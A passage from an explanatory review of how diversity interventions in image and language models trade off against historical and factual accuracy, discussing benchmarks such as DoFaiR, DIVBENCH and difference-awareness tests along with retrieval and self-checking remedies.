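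The experiment makes more sense as a simulation of a hidden instruction, where the user asked only for the negotiators and the company's software added the rest. The false picture is then a real error, but the fault lies with whoever wrote an instruction that applies to every request. DoFaiR shows how readily a model follows such an instruction at the expense of historical accuracy. A product's error rate also depends on whether its software adds the instruction to historical requests, which DoFaiR doesn't measure.

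The basic prompt raises the opposite problem, because it may have contained a diversity instruction too. OpenAI's *What’s new with DALL·E-3?* told developers that GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before DALL·E 3 received it, and that they couldn't switch this off. Microsoft's *prompt transformation* page says the same of DALL·E 3 on its own cloud service. In a forum thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, an OpenAI employee said developers could work around this by telling the rewriter to add no detail and use the prompt as it stood. The prompts listed for DoFaiR include no such wording, and the researchers used the interface's default settings, so GPT-4 must have rewritten the basic prompts as well.

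The published scores don't show whether those rewrites added ethnicities. Some plausibly did, since the developer who asked for one child named Kate got friends of five different descents. If so, the eight-point fall is only the difference between a strong diversity instruction and a weaker one, and the full loss of accuracy is larger. The rewriter could also have toned down the researchers' phrases or expanded on them. The interface returned the rewritten text with each picture, so repeating the experiment could have settled this.

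Stable Diffusion 2.0 gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers ran it themselves, with no rewriter between the prompt and the model. Its groups-present accuracy for race fell by 5.1 points with the first phrase and 2.9 with the second. DALL·E 3 lost more, but Stable Diffusion 2.0 was also worse at following instructions, and a model that only partly follows a request for diversity will lose less accuracy because of it.

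### A low starting point

The pictures produced from the basic prompts were often wrong, whatever GPT-4 did to those prompts. Judging by the dataset's own counts, a score of 64.90% means rather less than it appears to.

A system that drew only white people, whatever the request, would be about 72% accurate on race. According to the appendix, white people were present in 383 of the 600 race entries, and the seven groups were present 1,353 times in total. The system would therefore miss the other groups 970 times (1,353 − 383) and wrongly include white people 217 times (600 − 383), making 1,187 errors in 4,200 judgements. It would score about 81% on the largest group. Both figures are higher than DALL·E 3's with the basic prompt, even though such a system would not be accurate about the history of Africa or Asia.

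This is because most groups were absent from most events, so a picture that shows few groups is right about many absences. Largest-group accuracy has a similar weakness. A picture with the wrong largest group makes two errors (the group it shows as largest and the group that actually was) but still scores 71%. Scores of 72% and 77% are therefore closer to the bottom of the useful range than to the middle.

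The groups-present measure also deducts the same amount for leaving out a group that was there as for adding one that wasn't, though some omissions are hardly faults. If the record for a German army unit includes a few Indian volunteers, a picture of six white soldiers loses a mark for leaving them out, even though six soldiers picked at random from the unit would usually all have been white.

Despite these caveats, the fall from 64.90% to about 56.5% is real. Both models lost accuracy with both phrases, and the divergence figures show that they added groups as they did so. But DoFaiR is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, and it doesn't support the claim that pictures would be accurate if companies removed the diversity instruction.

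### A test that separates the two errors

Friedrich and colleagues built the DIVBENCH benchmark to measure over-diversification and under-diversification separately. It has only sixty entries. Twenty, such as "ceo" and "farmer", leave the person's gender and race open. Twenty fix gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and twenty fix race, such as "Maasai person" and "samurai". They generated 100 pictures per entry with each of nine models. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then labelled the people as male or female and as African, East Asian, Indian or Western.

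Precision and recall come from search research, but their meanings differ slightly here. Precision is the share of the pictures' labels that the request allows, so a low value indicates over-diversification. Recall is the share of the allowed labels that appear in the pictures, so a low value indicates under-diversification.

If every picture of a chief executive shows a Western man, both labels shown are correct, so precision is 100%. But a correct picture could show either of two genders and any of four races, and the set includes only two of those six labels, so recall is 33%. If some pictures of popes show women and others show men, the set includes two genders where only one is correct, so precision for gender falls to 50% while recall stays at 100%.

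Eight of the nine models had high precision, meaning they seldom added traits that a request ruled out. These were four versions of Stable Diffusion, two versions of Flux (an open model from Black Forest Labs), Google's Imagen 3 and DALL·E 3. Their recall varied widely, and most showed far too narrow a range of people on open requests. The ninth, Adobe's Firefly, had the highest recall but clearly tended to over-diversify, which fits its users' earlier reports of Black Vikings and an unwanted cast of comic book characters.

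Firefly also had the best overall score, because Friedrich and colleagues combined precision and recall into an F1 score that counts them equally. In an invented example, a model with 80% precision and 80% recall gets an F1 of 80%, while one with 100% precision and 50% recall gets 67%. The first model scores higher even though it draws some false popes. Whether it should depends on how bad a false pope is compared with a narrow range of executives, and using F1 settles this without any argument. Someone choosing a tool for history lessons would do better to look at precision alone.

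The researchers also made their own blind diversity layer by steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 towards random genders and races, whatever the prompt. Precision fell, as expected. This is a better imitation of what went wrong with Gemini than DoFaiR's phrases are, since no text in the prompt asked for variety. (They went on to test layers that read the request first, which did much better.)

DALL·E 3 appears much more accurate in DIVBENCH than in DoFaiR, probably mostly because the tests are designed differently. DoFaiR's prompts call for several faces in one picture, which are sorted into seven races, some of them hard to tell apart by sight. DIVBENCH's entries mostly name one kind of person and its racial categories are broader, so there are fewer ways to be wrong. DALL·E 3's rewriter also seems to have added diversity mainly when a prompt mentioned a group, as Baum and Villasenor found with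 their prompts about rich people. DoFaiR's group portraits would reveal this far more often than DIVBENCH's prompts for popes and samurai.

### Some of DIVBENCH's labels are doubtful

With twenty entries in a category, each counts for 5% of the result, so a few bad labels can distort it. Friedrich and colleagues say they checked their labels against Wikipedia and Wikidata. This works well for entries such as "president of the united states", an office that only men have held, but several other labels are hard to defend.

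The clearest mistake is "olympic medal winner", which appears in the table among the entries with a fixed race, although athletes of every race have won Olympic medals. A model that shows a realistic range of medallists would lose precision on this entry, and Firefly could lose the most because it varied people most.

"Conquistador" and "suffragette" are also on the fixed-race list. Juan Garrido, an African-born conquistador, took part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Sophia Duleep Singh, daughter of the last maharaja of the Sikh Empire, was a well-known suffragette in Britain. Such people were rare, so a set of pictures full of them would mislead, but a single picture of one would be accurate. "Roman legionary" raises a different problem, because Rome recruited soldiers in Syria and North Africa as well as in Europe, and it isn't obvious which of the four labels they should get.

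Other entries may be too permissive. "Sumo wrestler" counts as fully open, although professional sumo excludes women. "Wehrmacht soldier" has a fixed gender but no fixed race, which is strictly correct because the army had foreign volunteers. But a model could apparently produce a hundred pictures of East Asian men in German uniform without penalty, even though diverse Wehrmacht soldiers are Friedrich and colleagues' first example of what went wrong with Gemini.

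The problem in most of these cases is that the benchmark either allows a label or doesn't, so it cannot represent a trait that was possible but rare. The definitions of precision and recall, read literally, have the same limitation because they count which labels appear and not how often. One woman among a hundred chief executives would improve recall as much as fifty would.

The main finding probably holds despite these problems. Most models had poor recall on the open entries, and that result doesn't depend on the disputed labels. The figure for Firefly's low precision is less certain, but reporters and customers had already found the same fault by other means.

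### Errors about the past without a diversity layer

DoFaiR's low starting scores suggest that image models misrepresent history even when they aren't told to diversify. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) examined this directly in *Synthetic History*, a much larger study. They generated 30,000 pictures with three open models: Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux Schnell. Every prompt had the form "A person [activity] in the [time period]", with no diversity instruction, and the prompts covered 100 everyday activities, such as farming or listening to music, and ten periods from the seventeenth century to the twenty-first.

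The first test was for anachronisms. GPT-4o proposed objects that would be out of place in each scene and wrote a yes-or-no question about each one. Three vision-language models then answered the questions for every picture, and the majority answer was used. The method flagged 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the nineteenth century and 25% of its pictures of the 1930s, more than for either of the other models. Examples include headphones in the eighteenth century and a laptop in the 1930s. The method agreed with the majority of human judges 75% of the time, so the percentages are approximate.

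Modern audio equipment wasn't among the most frequent anachronisms overall, but when GPT-4o predicted it for a scene, the picture nearly always contained it. Prompts with "listening to music" apparently led to images with headphones even when they also specified "in the 18th century". Stable Diffusion had a similar problem with the prompt "a white poor person".

The results on people are weaker. No complete records exist of the race and sex of people who farmed or prayed in the seventeenth century, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić asked GPT-4o to estimate a plausible breakdown for each activity and period. They compared its estimates with historical statistics on education, farming and work, and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. Those statistics cover gender and continent but not race, so the racial estimates remain unchecked. The researchers call GPT-4o's estimates a coarse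 approximation and no substitute for historical records.

Compared with those estimates, the models generally drew too many white people, though the excess was smaller for the twenty-first century. Flux drew too many men even for cooking, which GPT-4o estimated was mostly women's work until the twentieth century. But it drew too many women for education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Images of religion and farming showed sudden jumps in the share of non-white people. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suspect that the models relied on what they had learned about the activity and made little use of the date.

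The prompts also never mention a place. "A person farming in the 17th century" could be in Bengal or Bavaria, so no single picture of that farmer can be wrong about race. The test instead compares the mix of people in the model's pictures with a guess at the world's mix. The anachronisms are firmer evidence of inaccuracy, because a laptop in the 1930s is wrong wherever the scene is set.

### What newer tests cover

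Since 2024, researchers have mainly tested whether newer models produce too little diversity. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares Google's Imagen 4 Fast with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Each prompt mentions a place, an occupation or a surname, with fifty of each, and the paper compares the resulting faces with public population data. Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two did, and the skin tones in its images were lighter and more uniform.

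Requests that mention a surname or a place make useful tests because they fall between open and constrained requests. A surname makes some races more likely without determining a person's race, so the right answer is a set of proportions rather than a list of permitted groups. Using proportions avoids DIVBENCH's difficulty with rare cases.

The other recent findings on race are similar. Both commercial models in Balestri's audit drew almost only white people for neutral prompts, and they also left out children and the elderly. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini's people and 31.7 for GPT's. Google's image generation caused a public scandal by showing too few white people, but recent audits find that its models show almost only white people. We can't tell from these audits whether the scandal caused the change, because they tested different models and used developer interfaces rather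 than the Gemini chatbot.

Results for gender are less uniform. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E almost always reversed the usual imbalance, and questions whether it was "over-correcting". Gupta and Brown's small trial of GPT-image-1 found a milder shift. The model drew men in 80% of its pictures of programmers, compared with 97% to 100% for open models, and in 70% of its pictures of firefighters, compared with 94% or more. All twenty of its construction workers were men. With twenty pictures per occupation, most of these figures could be off by about twenty percentage points.

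*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) comes closest to DoFaiR's original question. It introduces Fact-or-Fair, a checklist of objective questions based on real-world statistics and subjective questions based on common stereotypes, and applies it to six language models and four image models. It also proves mathematically that factuality and fairness trade off against each other. For example, if the true answer to a question is one group, a system that spreads its answers evenly over eight groups is right one time in eight, and any move towards the truth makes the spread less even. But this limit applies when one set of answers has to satisfy both standards. A system that distinguishes the two kinds of question can be factual on the objective ones and even-handed on the subjective ones.

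Nobody seems to have published a rerun of DoFaiR or DIVBENCH on current commercial products in 2026. The best available figure is still the 97% that OpenAI reported for 4o image generation in 2025. Newer history benchmarks measure other things. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests whether models detect modern objects in pictures of scenes from 1870 to 1929, not how often generators put them there.

WorldGenBench, which *ToolArtist* (2026) uses to evaluate image generators, scores each picture against a checklist of facts for its prompt, such as suitable clothing, local architecture, regional tools and livestock. A picture of a Black woman signing the Declaration of Independence could satisfy such a checklist if her coat, her quill and the hall behind her were right for 1776.

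## Can a system check the facts before it diversifies?

A diversity layer can avoid the worst errors if it determines which traits a request leaves open before varying any. Researchers have tried querying a language model about the people concerned, searching the web for evidence, and inspecting the finished picture for mistakes. All three methods improve test scores, but they work less well when few records exist or when the popular image of the subject is wrong.

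### Looking up who took part

After measuring what diversity phrases cost in accuracy, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* proposes a remedy called fact-augmented intervention. It works like this:

1. The software takes a request that already contains a diversity phrase, such as one for the negotiators of the Anglo-Siamese Treaty "from diverse racial groups".
2. It asks GPT-4o what the racial or gender distribution of those people was.
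3. GPT-4o summarises its answer as an instruction for an image model.
4. The software adds this instruction to the prompt, leaves the diversity phrase in place, and sends everything to DALL·E 3.

In one version, GPT-4o answers from what it learned in training. In the other, the software first searches Wikipedia, and GPT-4o then answers from the retrieved passages. The searches include a separate question about each group, such as whether any of the negotiators were Indian.

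Wan and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which was to tell a language model to "think step by step" about the request without asking it anything about history. These are DALL·E 3's scores for showing the right groups, in percent, under each of the two diversity phrases:

| Prompt | Race, "diverse" | Race, "irrespective" | Gender, "diverse" | Gender, "irrespective" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no diversity phrase | 64.90 | 64.90 | 78.36 | 78.36 |
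| Diversity phrase alone | 56.63 | 56.39 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| Phrase + step-by-step reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 | 70.00 | 71.83 |
| Phrase + GPT-4o's own knowledge | 66.09 | 60.89 | 80.22 | 78.08 |
| Phrase + Wikipedia | 68.55 | 69.46 | 77.50 | 79.25 |

On race, using Wikipedia more than offset the errors from the diversity phrase, cutting the number of racial groups that the average picture got wrong from about three to 2.2. Even so, the best race score in the table is below the roughly 72% that a system drawing only white people would get.

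Step-by-step reasoning brought the race scores most of the way back to the baseline but barely improved the gender scores, even though it gave the study's best score for identifying which sex was in the majority, 86.54%. The likely explanation is that the reasoning got the majority right but the picture included the other sex anyway, as happened with the treaty negotiators.

Wan and colleagues conclude that reasoning of this kind fails because nothing directs it towards the facts, and that both their methods do better. The gender results fit the first conclusion. The second is too broad, since reasoning slightly outscored GPT-4o's own knowledge on race when averaged over the two phrases (63.9% against 63.5%). They also claim that the remedy beats the basic prompt, but three of the eight results fall below it. Two of those are within a point, a difference that could easily be chance.

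The experiment also doesn't compare reasoning with retrieval, because the instructions for the Wikipedia version include "think step by step" too. It is fairer to conclude that reasoning helps more when someone asks the right question and supplies evidence. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its failures in 2024 are weak evidence about current reasoning models.

The Wikipedia version also used the same source and search procedure as the answer key, so its gain would probably be smaller on independently labelled events. Wan and colleagues deleted entries for which the search found no evidence, so the test leaves out the events where retrieval would perform worst. They also did not test the historical instruction without the diversity phrase, and that instruction alone might have worked even better.

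The method also needs an image model that can follow a long prompt. Stable Diffusion 2.0 couldn't, and its faces were so distorted that the classifier had trouble finding them. The researchers dropped it from this part of the study.

### Deciding which traits may vary

A system doesn't always need a full historical breakdown. For many requests it only has to decide whether sex and ancestry are open. Friedrich and colleagues gave this job to Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, which filled in the blanks in a sentence:

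"The face of a pope is that of a [gender] person from [ancestry] descent."

The software collects several completions for each request and takes a majority vote, because a single answer may be a fluke. The result should allow both sexes and every ancestry for "ceo", but only men, of any ancestry, for "pope".

The researchers then used these lists with Stable Diffusion 3.5 in two ways. In the first, they used a selective version of Fair Diffusion to steer the picture only on the open traits. In the second, they wrote the permitted traits into the prompt. They compared both methods with the unadjusted model, blind steering and Adobe's Firefly.

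Prompt rewriting had the highest precision and recall, so it was the best at avoiding both over-diversification and under-diversification. Selective steering came second on precision and third on recall, just behind Firefly.

Rewriting prompts even improved precision over the unadjusted model, perhaps because it states something the image model would otherwise have to infer. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that models did better with a word like "firewoman", which states the person's sex, than with "pope", which only implies it.

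Rewriting is the most likely cause of Gemini's female popes, but it also produced the best results here. The outcome depends on whether the system reads the request before choosing what to add. Selective steering likewise avoided the loss of precision seen with blind steering.

But including a language model in the system isn't enough. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that image models that process prompts through a language model followed those prompts closely but still showed strong demographic bias. It proposes FairPro, which replaces the fixed system prompt with instructions written for each request. These instructions are meant to identify the demographic assumptions in the prompt while preserving what the user meant.

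### Searching before drawing

Most recent work on factual images tries to depict products, buildings and events correctly by searching the web before generating the image. This work has little to do with diversity, but it provides the best available evidence of how much retrieval can help.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, built a system called ORIG that breaks a request into smaller questions, searches for text and pictures, discards what looks irrelevant and checks whether it has enough. If not, it searches again. It then writes a longer prompt and passes it to the image model with the best reference pictures. The researchers tested it on 514 requests, using true-or-false questions about each result. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image:

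| What the image model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 34.6% |
| A prompt that GPT-5 expanded from its own knowledge | 41.4% |
| A prompt and pictures from ORIG's web search | 51.4% |
| Correct references chosen by people | 81.8% |

The first figure is low partly because the researchers excluded requests that models could already handle without searching. The gap between the last two rows is more informative. Retrieval achieved about a third of the improvement that perfect references would have given, and even with perfect references, nearly a fifth of the answers were wrong.

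ORIG's searches found about 75% of the facts it needed, but many of those facts never made it into the picture. A third round of searching found almost nothing new and slightly lowered accuracy, to 50.9%, perhaps because the extra details and pictures interfered with image generation. Gathering too much evidence about the signers of a treaty could lower accuracy in the same way.

Search also gets harder when there is less to find. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for things that had appeared in the news only days earlier, such as a new product or football kit. Systems built on leading models found a correct reference picture for at most 51.5% of the requests. A smaller model trained for the task reached 67.2% by reading about the subject first, checking candidate pictures against the text and each other, and cropping them to show only the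 subject. Poorly documented history may pose similar problems, but checking pictures against each other could be risky there, since many film stills of cowboys may agree only because the films followed the same convention.

Other systems differ mainly in when and how they search. *World-To-Image* (2025) lets an agent choose between improving the prompt's wording and fetching pictures, and reports an 8.1% gain in accuracy on its own test of unfamiliar concepts. When *Gen-Searcher* came out in March 2026, it reported that only a few commercial models, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro, searched before drawing, and that they retrieved only text.

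None of these results measures whether the people depicted have the right sex or ancestry. In one example from *ToolArtist*, an image of a Whitechapel street in 1889 met six of ten points on a checklist, twice as many as either rival. But the points covered details such as cobblestones, gas lamps, a patched dress and horse manure.

### Checking the finished picture

Facts can get lost between the prompt and the picture, so it also makes sense to check the finished image. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a chain of language and vision models. For "the Statue of Liberty in 1890", one model lists facts that should be visible, and another extracts details from a reference photograph. A third compares the lists and removes anything unsupported or unnecessary. The system then turns each remaining fact into a question, such as whether the statue is copper-brown, as it hadn't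 yet turned green.

A vision-language model answers questions about the picture with "yes" (1 point), "unknown" (half a point) or "no" (0 points). If the picture scores below 20% on the basic questions about its subject, the system starts again. If it scores above 95% overall, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system sends it to an editing model with a specific correction.

On 99 history prompts, one round of correction raised Flux.1-dev's score from 74.58 to 81.20. Nano Banana Pro scored 87.76 without any correction, so using a better image model helped more than adding the checker. The corrected score is not independent, because FAGER both requested the changes and scored them. Some independent evidence supports its judgement, since it rated the real image at least as highly as the generated one in 83% of the history pairs, although ties counted as successes.

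FAGER's most useful idea for this problem is its definition of a fact, which excludes conventional depictions. Diagrams often colour oxygen atoms red, for example, but a picture of a water molecule isn't wrong if it uses another colour. The same principle would stop a checker from "correcting" a Black cowboy into a white one. Lim and colleagues haven't tested this use, and their named categories of fact, which include counting, shape and colour, don't cover sex or ancestry.

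### When the familiar picture is wrong

*FairImagen* (2025) shows how easily a convention can be mistaken for a fact. It describes a method that reduces bias by adjusting the prompt's embedding, and tests whether the method leaves fixed traits unchanged, using the prompts "the Pope", "the King of France" and "a middle ages blacksmith". The paper counts it as a success that the blacksmiths stayed mostly male, and as an error that a rival method drew some women.

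The pope and the king are sound examples because only men could hold those roles. Most medieval blacksmiths were also men, but no rule required it, and some women did the work. Katherine of Bury, for example, ran the royal forge at the Tower of London in the 1340s. A set of pictures of medieval blacksmiths would therefore be more accurate with a few women than with none.

Cowboys are a clearer case because the numbers are larger. A widely quoted estimate is that about a quarter of the cowboys who worked the cattle trails after the American Civil War were Black. Historians disagree about the figure but agree that there were many Black cowboys. Many other cowboys were Mexican, and Westerns mostly left out both groups.

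Suppose the estimate is right and a system follows the rule "draw the largest group". Every cowboy it draws will be white. Yet if someone picked four real cowboys at random, at least one would be Black 68% of the time:

1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.68

A single picture of four white cowboys isn't false, but a thousand of them misrepresent the trade, which also included Black and Latino men. Each picture would get a perfect score on DoFaiR's largest-group measure, but would lose at least some points on its groups-present measure because those men are missing.

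Majority voting can have the same effect. Suppose a language model mentions Black cowboys in 30% of its completions, and a group needs more than half the votes to get onto the permitted list. Black cowboys then make the list about 16% of the time with five completions, and about 8% of the time with eleven. Extra votes make the system more consistent, but here that means it makes the same mistake more often. DIVBENCH might not detect this, because it gives "conquistador" and "roman legionary" a fixed race, so a vote for the familiar answer could count as correct.

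Roman Britain is harder, because nobody knows the proportions. A tombstone at South Shields commemorates Regina, the British wife of Barates of Palmyra, in Syria. Another inscription places a unit of Moors, from North Africa, at a fort on Hadrian's Wall in the third century. So a mixed garrison is plausible. But the inscriptions don't record anyone's skin colour, no surviving census gives the share of people from overseas, and modern racial categories fit these people badly.

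The evidence can also change. Researchers first thought that the Beachy Head Woman, a Roman-era skeleton from the south coast of England, had sub-Saharan African ancestry. Later work pointed to Cyprus, and a DNA study published in 2025 found that she most likely came from the local population. A system that looked her up would have depicted her in three different ways over about a decade, each time with a source supporting it.

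A system can partly check the facts by asking for proportions instead of a list of permitted groups. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) have a language model return each group's share, with sources and a confidence score. In their example for "a doctor", the shares are 55.2% white, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, so a set of 100 pictures would include about six Black doctors. A similar breakdown for cowboys would include the minority without making it half the set.

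But the accuracy of the shares depends on the model's knowledge. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić checked estimates from four language models against historical statistics. GPT-4o came closest, while the weakest model was off by an average of 7.66 percentage points. Those statistics go back only to the nineteenth century, and estimates for earlier periods often can't be checked.

When its confidence is low, Nizam and Davis's system defaults to equal shares of six skin types. That is reasonable for "a smiling person", the kind of prompt they tested. They didn't test historical requests, but a request for villagers in tenth-century Norway could plausibly trigger the same default, because no statistics exist, and the result would look much like Gemini's Vikings.

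## Does the same conflict arise in text?

A language model faces the same conflict when someone asks it to name or describe people. It could answer a request for ten notable physicists with Einstein, Newton, Bohr and seven other European men. Replacing three of them with Marie Curie, Chien-Shiung Wu and Abdus Salam would make the list more varied, and every name would still be correct. A more specific request leaves less room for such substitutions. A list of people who won the Nobel Prize in Physics before 1963 can include only one woman, Curie, because no other woman had won it by then.

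A question about who could legally hold an office may leave no room for diversity in the answer. India reserves some parliamentary seats for the Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities) and others for the Scheduled Tribes (indigenous communities). Only a member of a Scheduled Tribe can hold a seat reserved for the Scheduled Tribes, so an answer that added other communities for balance would be false. Such an error would not necessarily come from a lack of information. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash sorted 129 of 130 members from reserved seats into the right category by name alone, although it may have recognised some of the politicians.

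### Adding variety to lists of names

*Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* (Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues, 2023) reports that Flan-PaLM, a Google model now long out of date, suggested Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs when asked for chief executives to follow. All three are white men, and Jobs died in 2011.

Their remedy has the model improve its own answer:

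1. The model answers the request.
2. It writes five critiques of how the answer lacks diversity.
3. It reads all the critiques together and writes five new drafts.
4. It votes several times on which draft is most diverse and best answers the question, and the draft with the most votes wins.

The researchers asked for people from 105 professions and measured the variety within each answer as entropy, in bits. Entropy is 0 if everyone in the answer belongs to one group and 1 if half are men and half are women. A list of nine men and one woman scores 0.47.

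| Method | Ethnicity (bits) | Gender (bits) | Answers that named anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.02 | 26% |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 24% |
| Five example answers | 0.77 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Critique and voting | 0.76 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Critique and voting, with five examples | 1.08 | 0.49 | 96% |

Simply telling the model to be diverse barely helped. Critique and voting helped much more, but even the best gender score was about what a group of nine men and one woman would get.

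The gain in the table is somewhat inflated, because answers that named nobody counted as having no diversity. Among answers that did name people, the gender score works out to about 0.08 for the plain request and 0.35 for critique and voting, so most of the improvement remains.

The study provides much less evidence about correctness. Its automatic helpfulness score measured whether an answer named any people but not whether they belonged to the profession, so including a chemist in a list of physicists would not have lowered the score. Human raters found the new answers more helpful in 92% of ratings, but the plain answers often named nobody. The voting step offers some protection against errors because its criteria include relevance as well as diversity, much like a re-ranker's.

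Lahoti and colleagues tested requests whose wording constrains the answer, such as "female musicians". With critique and voting, the model mostly kept to women while varying their ethnicity. It was most likely to include men when given five example answers. The researchers didn't test constraints that come from history or law, as in a list of popes.

*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) later reused the professions and increased variety by prompting models in several languages.

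Fiction is closer to image generation, because the model has to invent a particular person. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote stories about births and deaths in Indian states. When the prompt didn't ask for diversity, the birth stories over-represented the General castes (those that don't qualify for reserved seats) in every state. Asking for diversity removed the excess in some cases, but in Uttar Pradesh these castes remained over-represented by 43 percentage points. No single story was false, so this is under-diversification.

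### When groups really do differ

Many tests of fairness in language models change the demographic group named in a question and penalise the model if its answer changes. This is a sensible test for a loan application, but a poor one for a question about US conscription, which has applied only to men.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 treated ignoring group differences as the ideal. As an example of the resulting errors, they report that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, said military fitness requirements were the same for men and women, which was untrue at the time.

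They built eight sets of 2,000 questions. Four are descriptive, meaning they ask about facts: religious populations, occupations, US discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One question asks whether a synagogue hiring an executive director could restrict its search to Reform Jews. It could, because US law lets religious organisations prefer members of their own faith.

The other four sets cover harmful assumptions, offensive statements, affirmative action and cultural appropriation. They are normative, meaning that the answers depend on values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans as management analysts, and the benchmark scores yes as correct. Someone who opposes affirmative action would answer no without getting any fact wrong, so only the descriptive half measures factual accuracy.

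In each set, half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half for treating them alike. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 60%. Its contextual awareness, which penalises unwarranted distinctions, is 600 / (600 + 200) = 75%.

GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on these measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

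### Telling a model to be unbiased

Wang and colleagues then added four kinds of debiasing prompt to three of the larger models. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was larger on the normative questions, but factual answers also got worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither sex was. The asylum questions were the exception, perhaps because the prompts made models less likely to deny asylum to both groups.

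One prompt stated that considering any protected characteristic was illegal, so a model that then ignored religion was partly following the instruction. This explanation is weaker for "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", which doesn't ask for anything false. By contrast, prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. No single instruction worked for both kinds of question, just as no single target distribution suits both doctors and eighteenth-century signers.

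In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues repeated the normative half on newer models in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* The table shows difference awareness, in percent, before and after the researchers asked the model to make its answer unbiased.

| Questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi-K2.6 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17.2 → 0.0 | 42.2 → 6.5 | 38.2 → 39.4 |
| Offensive statements | 27.1 → 8.9 | 49.7 → 26.0 | 13.1 → 50.5 |
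| Affirmative action | 76.8 → 4.8 | 29.2 → 20.4 | 11.8 → 5.1 |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8 → 2.1 | 62.7 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 28.4 |

The effect clearly persists in some recent models, although GLM-5.1 improved on two of the four sets. The researchers also repeated the question without any instruction. The difference-awareness score published for GPT-5.6 Luna on affirmative action in that condition, 6.4%, would be an equally steep fall, but it can't be right because a model with that score could answer at most 53.2% of all the questions correctly, and its reported accuracy in the same condition was 67.75%. Two rows have almost certainly swapped labels, in which case repetition alone lowered the score only to 63.1% and the instruction caused most of the drop.

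These results have two other limits. The models had to answer with a single token (here, one letter), so they couldn't reason first. The researchers also left out the factual questions, because a wrong answer there might only mean that the model lacked the relevant information.

Zhang and colleagues propose having the model decide whether group membership matters before it answers. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. But on affirmative action, GPT-5.6 Luna decided that group membership mattered in 96.7% of questions, when it actually mattered in half. Its difference awareness rose to 89.7%, while its overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. When the researchers supplied the correct decision, accuracy reached 85.9%. Deciding first therefore helps only if the model classifies the request correctly, as with the image systems that choose which traits to vary.

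All these scores also depend on how the test presents its questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 22 combinations of answer format and response order. For a typical model and question set, these choices explained about 90% of the variation in difference awareness. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so the 90% doesn't measure the effect of formatting relative to real differences between models. The effect on rankings is more worrying, because changing the format could move a model from near the top to near the bottom.

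Training may work better than prompting. *DART* (2026) reports that a training method raised a small Llama model's accuracy on difference-awareness questions from 39.0% to 68.8%, though the method needed an extra stage to repair explanations that had become more harmful. The paper also notes that the field still lacks a large benchmark independent of the one by Wang and colleagues.

### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

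*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, bases its checklist on 19 US statistics, including unemployment, voter turnout and life expectancy. The objective questions ask which sex or racial group has the highest or lowest rate. The subjective questions describe four invented people and ask, for example, which is least likely to have shoplifted. A group's crime rate can't settle that, so the checklist treats a random choice as ideal.

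These are some of the scores, in percent. Guessing would get about 50 on sex and 25 on race.

| Model | Objective, sex | Objective, race | Subjective, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (text) | 95.6 | 54.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (text) | 94.4 | 44.4 | 97.9 |
| DALL·E 3 (images) | 58.4 | 30.3 | 90.6 |
| Midjourney (images) | 48.9 | 25.4 | 87.5 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro (images) | 49.1 | 23.5 | 61.0 |

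The language models were less even-handed when the subjective question included the real statistics. They then chose someone from the racial group with the highest rate 44% to 53% of the time when asked for the most likely person, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

The low image scores are hard to interpret. The prompt was for a portrait of someone "representing" the highest or lowest rate, but a portrait of a man isn't a claim that men have a higher rate than women.

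The formal trade-off is between accuracy and evenness, which is entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a question has four options and the model gives the right one with probability a, the proof shows that:

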